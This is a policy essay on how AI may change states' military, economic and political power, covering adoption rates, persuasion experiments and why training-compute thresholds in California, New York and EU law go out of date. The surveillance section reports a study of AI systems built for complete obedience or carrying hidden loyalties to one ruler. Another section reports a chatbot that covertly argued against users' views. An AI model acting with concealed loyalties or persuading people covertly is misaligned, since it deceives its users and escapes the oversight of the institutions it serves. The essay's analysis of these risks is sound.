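An economy can add machines fairly quickly, but it takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker. AI could remove this difference, because anyone who owns a trained system can copy it onto as many chips as they can get. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as turning capital into labour. A country's economic power would then depend on how capable its AI was and how many chips the country had to run it. If the AI's work earned enough to buy chips for more AI workers, growth could become self-sustaining.

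Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States had more than five million AI processors in early 2026. Running the best reasoning models of the time, these processors could generate several times as much text in a day as all the books in history contain. But nobody had found a way to use that much text to fundamentally change national power.

Forecasts for more capable systems show much larger effects. Pruet and colleagues cite economic modelling by Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years, or grows by about 26% a year. The forecast assumes that AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far.

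Economists have long raised the problem of bottlenecks. Imagine an economy that needs all its tasks done in fixed proportions. AI takes over a share *s* of the work at no cost, and people move to whatever is left. Output can then rise by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *s*)

If AI does half the work, output at most doubles. At 90% it can rise tenfold and at 99% a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from automating the last tenth of the work. AI could therefore do much of a country's work without making it vastly richer. This is a pessimistic case, because in a real economy people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. In Epoch's model, large gains come before AI can do every task.

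American productivity figures up to the autumn of 2026 are far from the dramatic forecast. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), close to the average annual growth of 2.2% since 1947. At 2.4% a year, output per hour would take about 29 years to double.

The third quarter alone was more striking, with output per hour growing at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked didn't change. But quarterly rates vary a lot, and the bureau's first estimate was 3.6% (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). That 1.3-point revision is larger than the AI effect most people would be looking for.

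AI may well have contributed to faster growth in output per hour. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, against 1.5% over the previous twelve years, though the later period also includes the pandemic. In discussing the second-quarter figures, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) listed early effects of AI adoption alongside other efficiency gains and better allocation of workers. The AI boom also raises measured output before AI does any useful work, because a new data centre counts as output when it is built, whether or not it is later used.

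Labour's share of income is even harder to interpret. If AI were replacing workers, one would expect their pay to make up a smaller share of what businesses produce. That share was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, noted that it had been 63.9% in early 2000, and it was falling long before chatbots were widely used. It has fallen quickly since the first quarter of 2026, by one percentage point, and AI could be part of the reason. But the figure doesn't distinguish the effect of AI from those of weaker bargaining power, higher profit margins or a shift towards industries that employ fewer people.

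These statistics rule out an American productivity boom as large as forecast up to that autumn. They can't show how much AI added, or whether the United States gained on China, which would require comparable Chinese figures. Output per hour would also hardly reflect some of the changes that matter most to a state, such as a discovery that exposed every submarine in the Atlantic.

A lower labour share of income could still affect political power, because a government that gets most of its revenue from the owners of data centres has less reason to keep workers content.

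### Persuasion

Governments have always tried to influence what people think, at home and abroad, and AI could give them an unlimited supply of skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

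The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person, while AI raised 21 pence more.

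AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent another eight hours training against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

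These participants had agreed to a conversation, usually about 15 minutes long. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

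The stealth campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The campaign shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the conversation shifted it by 21. The 95% interval for the 1-point shift ran from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that measure could be zero.

The main difficulty was getting basic income to come up in conversation. After five weeks it had come up for only a third of the stealth group, so the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics for everyone. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, though. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did encounter the subject, it would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The chatbot mostly mentioned basic income in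 passing, which left little room for the many claims that worked so well in the other study.

A government that secretly controlled a popular chatbot would probably have the same problem. Text messages might work better because the sender chooses the subject, but people can ignore them. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the companies that build the most persuasive models can choose which positions to promote with them. This would give some power to any government with authority over those companies.

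### Surveillance and rule without cooperation

Governments can already record people at little expense, but paying staff to listen to the recordings is expensive. In a country of 50 million where each person speaks on the phone for ten minutes a day, the secret police would need about a million full-time listeners to hear everything. An AI system could transcribe and search all the calls, then link them to records of people's payments and movements. Several of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried about authoritarian governments using AI this way. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and suggest that AI surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

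However, a state that can find dissidents can't necessarily control them. If the system wrongly flagged just 1% of those 50 million people, the police would have half a million false leads to follow. The state would also need officers willing to make the arrests.

AI might eventually replace the officers as well. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and officials to carry out their orders. In an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson explained that this spreads power because soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and civil servants who dislike a surveillance programme can question its legality or work slowly. If AI systems built for "complete obedience" did these jobs, nobody in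 the chain of command would refuse. The report also describes AI systems with hidden loyalties to one person, which ministries and armies could adopt before anyone noticed.

For this forecast to come true, a ruler would need large numbers of robots or drones as well as advanced AI, because today's frontier models can't patrol a city. Davidson puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" within five years at perhaps 50%, but many experts would disagree. A ruler who replaced the army with machines would also depend on whoever built and updated them. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, and because some human soldiers take bribes, this might make a coup harder than it is now.

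Fearon expects AI to weaken governments more than it strengthens them. It could help terrorists and other small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and help almost anyone run propaganda that leaves people unsure whom to trust. A divided and suspicious public makes it harder for a government to do anything that needs wide cooperation, including defending itself. The effects could also differ between countries at the same time, with AI strengthening a police state's control over its people while making a neighboring democracy harder to govern.

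### How large a change is "substantial"?

No single numerical threshold will work for all three kinds of power. For military power, a reasonable test is whether a rival loses an option it relied on, such as retaliating after a nuclear attack or defending its airspace. A slight improvement in AI capability can be enough to cause such a loss. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a military move that looks good until, say, the eighth step. A planner who can see only seven steps ahead would fall into this trap, but seeing two steps further would be enough to avoid it.

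For economic power, speed matters most, because a slow shift gives the other side time to respond. If one of two equal economies grew by 26% a year and the other by 3%, the first would be twice as large in under three and a half years. If the gap were 0.2 percentage points, the difference between America's latest productivity figure and its long-run average, that would take about 350 years. A possible threshold is doubling in relative size within a decade, which requires growing about 7 percentage points faster each year. It is somewhat arbitrary, but it separates the forecast growth from ordinary good fortune.

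It is harder to say when a change in political power is substantial. A one-point shift in the vote can decide a close election, but the winner still faces the same courts, army and civil service. The change is more clearly substantial when a government no longer needs the consent of people who could previously have stopped it. The equivalent abroad would be getting another government to do something that its voters or officials would otherwise have blocked.

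By these tests, today's frontier models come closest in cyber operations, especially against states with poorly defended networks.

| Stage | Military power | Economic power | Political power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today's frontier** | **Evidence:** models break into practice networks unaided, without active defenders. **Forecast:** the same against defended military networks | **Evidence:** US output per hour up 2.4% in a year, close to the long-run average; AI's share unknown | **Evidence:** AI beats elite debaters in text, but the effect mostly fades; eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved support by about 1 point |
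| **AGI** | **Forecast:** weapons science perhaps ten times as fast; Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive | **Forecast:** world productivity doubles in three years, if AGI needs only 2,500 times more training compute; bottlenecks could prevent this | **Forecast:** surveillance of whole populations; obedient AI in place of some officials and soldiers |
| **Superintelligence** | **Forecast:** "subnuclear dominance" or a "strategic monopoly", according to Hendrycks and colleagues; Fearon disputes the monopoly | **Forecast:** output depends mainly on chips and the quality of AI; no reliable estimate of growth | **Forecast:** rule that no longer depends on human cooperation, if the ruler can control the AI |

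## Why does the same AI give states different amounts of power?

Two states can have identical copies of an AI model and gain very different amounts of power from it. One may have more chips to run it on, or its army may use the model every day while the other's is still discussing a trial. The gain also depends on how far behind rivals are and how well they can defend themselves. Because a model's strategic impact depends on its setting, tests of the model alone can measure only part of that impact.

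The number of copies a state can run is the easiest part of the setting to estimate. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a rough measure of the computing power of linked AI chips, and China had about 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. If each country ran the same model on all of its chips, the United States would run about five copies for every Chinese one. The extra copies would hardly matter for some jobs, such as finding a flaw in an air defence system, because one copy might be enough. But if the job were searching a whole population's phone calls, five times as many copies could do about five times as much work.

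The same model can matter more or less depending on defences. The Firefox attacks described earlier exploited flaws after the fixes were public but before they had reached users. If one country's ministries install fixes within two days and another's take a month, the slower country is vulnerable for about fifteen times as long. It could remove most of that disadvantage by installing fixes faster.

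### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Their follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, contrasts power with capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Developers can raise a system's capability in a laboratory, but how much power this gives anyone depends on what people connect the system to and what they let it do.

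Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from doctors who had already spotted the sepsis. A program that finds submarines in old sonar recordings could fail at sea for a similar reason.

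Even a tool that works takes time to spread. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. The gains came after factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Generative AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

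If AI spreads this slowly, the country that invents a system may gain less from it than a country that uses it more. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases this argument on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, which he discussed in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). In testimony to the US Senate, Ding (2023) argued that a state's capacity to spread new technology can predict its long-term growth better than its capacity to innovate. According to Lawfare, he also thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts imply. *AGI is not a milestone* points to China's lag in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. On this view, China could build a model as good as the best American one and still gain less economic power from it.

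Armed forces also have to work out how to use what they buy. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes AI as more like electricity or the combustion engine, which made many weapons possible, than like any single weapon. In 1940 the French and British had at least as many tanks as the Germans, but Germany had grouped its tanks into fast-moving divisions and given them radios. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and that a military that can't absorb AI can't benefit from it, however much is available.

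Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, calls the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. He said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1% of the American defence budget. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* thinks a three-month lead in models could disappear quickly if the other side is better at using AI in operations.

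The case for slow adoption is strongest for economic power. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics. An intelligence service that already employs good hackers has no factories to redesign, so it could start using a new model within days to break into networks. Retraining an entire army would take much longer.

### What if the fastest adopters matter most?

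*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the two focus on the most cautious adopters of AI, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions, even though hospitals may have been slow to buy sepsis predictors. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

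These figures count the people who use AI but don't measure how much they achieve with it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan counts as a user even if the plan never changes. Widespread use is therefore consistent with the small share of working hours that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

The stronger part of the reply is that the AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects AI companies to adopt AI fastest because they are skilled at using it and face little regulation. Caution may not slow armed forces much either. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly.

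*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (AI Scenarios, 2025) argues that once AI does most AI research, recursive self-improvement will widen the leader's advantage until access to the best AI outweighs every other source of national strength. It also argues that if progress stalls before then, no single factor will decide the outcome, and the future will be much harder to predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor think bottlenecks such as computing costs and the need for real-world data will probably prevent this, though they accept they could be wrong. Their view now looks somewhat less likely, since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But faster progress doesn't necessarily mean a growing lead. If rivals can get similar help from models that are six months older, they will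 speed up too. The lead will grow only if the best model is enough better than those older ones to outweigh what rivals gain by copying.

### A worked example

Suppose State A gets an AI system a year before State B. Each year after getting it, A extends its use to another 10% of relevant work, and B to another 30%. Eighteen months after A starts, both states use the system in 15% of that work. Three years after A starts, A uses it in 30% and B in 60%, so A's head start has given it no lasting lead.

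Now suppose A's AI does AI research. The two systems are equally good when B starts, but A's improves faster from then on. We can compare the two states by multiplying the share of work each does with AI by the quality of its system, with B's quality set to 1.

| Time since A's start | State B | State A, equal quality | State A, quality lead grows 40% a year | State A, quality lead doubles every year |
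|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 15 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| 2 years | 30 | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| 3 years | 60 | 30 | 59 | 120 |
| 4 years | 90 | 40 | 110 | 320 |

If A's quality lead doubles every year, B never catches up, even though it adopts AI three times as fast. B catches up only if A's lead grows by less than about 51% a year. At 40%, B overtakes A after about 21 months, but A moves ahead again soon after the third year. An analyst who compared them after two years would conclude that adoption mattered more than invention, but that conclusion would no longer hold at four years.

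Multiplying quality by adoption is a crude measure because it counts doubling a system's quality the same as doubling its use. This overstates the power A gains from AI if the economy has bottlenecks that only wide adoption can remove. It understates that power if one discovery in a single laboratory, such as a way to track submarines, would outweigh all of B's office work.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a fuller model for RAND, in which a leading and a following economy differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have. When hardware isn't scarce and any initial head start has ended, the gaps between them change as follows:

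change in quality gap = *λ*<sub>x</sub> × quality gap + *β* × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = *ρ* × quality gap + *λ*<sub>z</sub> × deployment gap

Each *λ* is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink by itself, and is negative if the follower tends to catch up, for instance by copying. *β* measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and *ρ* measures how far better AI leads to wider use. Even if both *λ*s are negative, the lead grows when *βρ* is greater than *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub>. If both are −0.2, for example, the lead grows if *β* and *ρ* are each slightly above 0.2. A country could therefore pull ahead without recursive self-improvement, because using AI improves it and better AI gets more use. If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, the lead always grows in this model.

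When Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values, leads grew in about 80% of them. The simulations drew *λ*<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in more than 60% of them, and leads were bound to grow in those. The 80% is therefore not the probability that leads will grow in reality. A more informative result is that *λ*<sub>x</sub> was positive in 96% of the cases where the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. This supports the view in AI Scenarios that automated research would matter more than anything else, but it can't show whether *λ*<sub>x</sub> will be positive.

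### How long do leads last?

So far, leads in model quality have been short. *AGI is not a milestone* put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind leading American ones in spring 2025. That summer, Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* put the best open models, which anyone can download, roughly half a year behind the frontier. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point attributes this to the free movement of ideas through publications, open models and researchers who change countries. If nobody can keep an idea to themselves, the advantage goes to whoever has the chips, talent and organisation to use it fastest.

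By late 2026 Chinese open models were in use well beyond China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) described a report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. It named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using such models, which are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. A model built in China can therefore add to American output, but the chairs called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. GLM 5.3, which built the attacks on Firefox, is also Chinese, but anyone can download it, so China's government has no special access to its capabilities.

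Chinese developers depend on foreign technology too. They have rented time on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, so they didn't have to import the chips. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects that losing this access entirely would double the gap between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

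A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. The slowdown would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. With fewer chips, each one might well be further behind.

The short leads of 2025 are only moderate evidence about the next few years, because AI did less of the research then and Chinese companies could rent chips more freely. Leicht also notes that American developers still dominate the complex agent systems behind much recent progress, although Chinese and open models have been catching up in other respects. Segal writes that countries trailing both the United States and China could fall even further behind if models keep needing enormous amounts of computing power and AI can speed up its own development.

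### What can a threshold for one model measure?

In the first version of the worked example, B gets twice as much use as A from an identical system after three years. A threshold based on the system's test score would treat the two states the same. It could also exclude the more important system. An older model that falls below the threshold may do more for a state that uses it everywhere than a newer one does for a state that barely uses it. If anyone can download the model, its developer can't know which states will use it.

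One remedy is to measure states as well as models. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. They also suggest measuring how long a government would take to redirect its country's chips in an emergency, since a country with many scattered data centres might respond slowly. Sytsma recommends watching for signs that leads have begun to grow instead of fade, such as faster deployment and heavier investment in hardware. Governments could exchange such figures under a treaty, but the figures are much less suitable for a law on whether a company may train its next model, because the company controls hardly any of them.

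A threshold for a single model makes most sense for abilities whose effects depend least on the setting. The best candidate is the ability to do AI research, because the company that builds the model is also its first user and already has the chips and skilled staff. *AGI is not a milestone* dismisses AGI as a threshold but calls for early warning of recursive self-improvement, which the AI Futures Project also regards as the main danger. Testers would have to check whether a model can do AI research before the company starts using it internally, because by the time of a public release it may already have spent months helping to build its successor.

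## Why do training-compute thresholds go out of date?

Lawmakers who set a threshold for a single model need something they can measure before anyone uses the model, and most so far have chosen training compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend that choice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Developers can estimate the total in advance, and outsiders can partly check it, for instance by asking whoever supplied the chips. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

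These advantages depend on compute tracking ability, and for several years it did. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. After allowing for release date and developer, they found that ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

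### The thresholds in law

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report to the government on any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but American states kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The California Department of Technology must advise by January 1, 2027 on whether to update that definition. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains or begins training such a model, and must then publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier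 model. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with an Illinois law that also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can try to rebut the presumption.

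### How to count to 10<sup>26</sup>

For an ordinary language model, a good estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Calculating how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

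A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens uses 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, operations, which is just below SB 53's threshold. Training it on 42 trillion tokens would put it just above the threshold, although users would be unlikely to notice any difference.

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the same 40 trillion tokens. That is above the European threshold but far below California's.

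After pretraining, developers also fine-tune models on narrower data and train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The text that the California Legislature passed counts the compute used for this training and for any other material modification a developer makes to an earlier model. The 40-trillion-token model would therefore cross the threshold if its later training took more than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 4% of the original run. Three updates that each used 1.5% of the original compute would be enough, so a model could become a frontier model months after its release without any single large update.

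Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to audit. Much of the computing is used to generate the model's attempts at tasks, many of which the developer throws away. The most natural reading of SB 53 includes that computing, but the law isn't explicit, and a developer that would fall just under the threshold without it would have a reason to leave it out.

### How fast a fixed threshold decays

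Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer can reproduce the capability with

10<sup>26</sup> / *r*<sup>t</sup>

If efficiency rises by a factor of *r* each year, the training compute needed for a given capability falls to a tenth of its original level after 12 / log<sub>10</sub>(*r*) months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first required 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP requires 10<sup>25</sup> after about 15 months and 10<sup>24</sup> after about two and a half years.

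Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the dangers of superintelligence, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, the analyst fitted a line over time through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line implies a 16-fold efficiency gain each year, and an average that gives more weight to the levels the analyst trusted most implies a 60-fold gain. At those rates, the tenfold fall in compute takes ten months and seven months respectively.

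These figures measure "catch-up" progress, meaning how much less compute it takes to repeat what somebody has already done. A developer catching up knows the goal is reachable, can copy published methods and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Leaders trying to get a better model from the same compute have fewer of these advantages, so progress at the frontier can be slower.

Estimates also differ in how much of training they cover. An earlier study by Ho and others found a threefold gain each year from 2012 to 2023, but it dealt with pretraining and so missed most of the later training behind recent models. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared among developers gave a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. They also found that the compute required for the smallest model from a major developer to reach a fixed, low score fell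 50-fold over the period they studied. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho warned that analysts often fit such trends to only a handful of models, which has occasionally produced absurd results such as 30,000-fold a year. Even tenfold looks suspicious over a long period, because it would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that better training data explains much of the gain.

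| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others (2024) | 3× | 25 months | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | 22 months | Improvements shared across the field, 2022–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 15 months | Progress on many benchmarks merged into one scale |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 10× (2× to 50×) | 12 months (40 to 7) | One researcher's judgement about all stages of training |
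| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 10 to 7 months | Catch-up, including later training |

A new method may also cut compute by a larger factor in a large training run than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the standard design for language models today, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target for prediction error, but only 1/29 to reach a harder one. Their largest model had fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying this result to modern systems is a long extrapolation. If the pattern holds, developers with little compute gain less from new methods than the headline rates imply, and a low threshold should go out of date more slowly than a high one.

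The catch-up rate is the right one to use for a law meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. The rate for such abilities is probably somewhat lower than MIRI's figures, because developers of small models often train for well-known benchmarks and have less reason to train for abilities like weapons design. If a law is meant to cover only the best models at any given time, the amount of compute leading developers use matters more.

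### When leading models fall below the threshold

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, although some of them advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it seems to cover much the same compute as the law's threshold.

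So most of that year's Claude models weren't frontier models under SB 53, and the law didn't require transparency reports for them. Anthropic was probably still a frontier developer, because training, or beginning to train, even one model above the threshold is enough to qualify. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, considers a figure of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Claude Fable 5.0. If methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, as Nesov also supposes, a competitor could now match that model with about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company that trained only models below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable those models were.

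*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. When a leading model falls below the threshold, that evidence depends largely on what the developer chooses to publish.

Outsiders had expected much higher numbers. Four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the cutoff was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10<sup>27</sup>. By Kaplan's account, some frontier models were less than ten times above the cutoff. Anthropic had given an earlier hint of this when it told a writer, in a remark that Willison (2025) reproduced,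 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10<sup>26</sup> model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Mertens and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, attributing 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They estimate that GPT-4.5, the top model in the latest part of their data, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the top model in the earliest part.

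That increase looks too large. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which by the formula took about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Multiplying by 5,000 gives about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> for GPT-4.5, four times Sacks's figure for the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI hasn't published the actual figure, but Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, and estimates for GPT-4.5 may be too. The study also found GPT-4.5 less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's, which is consistent with an overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

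Even a tenfold error probably wouldn't reverse the result. On the study's scale, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 2.9 to a model's score. A 500-fold increase would still add 2.1, while the shared improvements in method add only 0.7. Compute was probably the main driver until early 2025, when the data end. After that the pattern changed. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Ho also observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Much of the disagreement with Kaplan may therefore come from looking at different years.

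### Computing that the total leaves out

A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute used to run a model after training. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token it generates. If a million copies each generated a million tokens a day, they would use as much compute in 120 days as pretraining did.

Compute during use can partly replace compute during training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that a program for the board game Hex could play equally well with a tenth of the training compute if it had about 15 times as much compute during the game. The ratio will differ for language models, but reasoning models rely on the same tradeoff when they work through a problem at length before answering. Counting compute during use toward the legal threshold wouldn't help much, because a developer can't know in advance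 how heavily people will use a model.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can also produce a capable model that falls below a compute threshold. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the original training compute. At that ratio, a developer could distil a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP into one trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below even the European threshold. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for frontier models.

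SB 53 adds up the training that a developer applies to an earlier model, but a student model trained from scratch on a teacher's text is arguably a new model. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic data. This closes little of the gap, because having the 400-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens takes only 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 4% of what its own pretraining took. The New York legislature's original text of the RAISE Act, from June 2025, addressed the problem more directly by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

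### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They recommend using it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and want regulators to use other evidence to decide what the developer must do.

This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models. If a model above the threshold turns out to be safe, its developer loses only the cost of the closer look. Sacks worries about that cost for smaller companies, but a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations wouldn't affect very small ones, because a training run of that size costs about $14 million. That estimate assumes an Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

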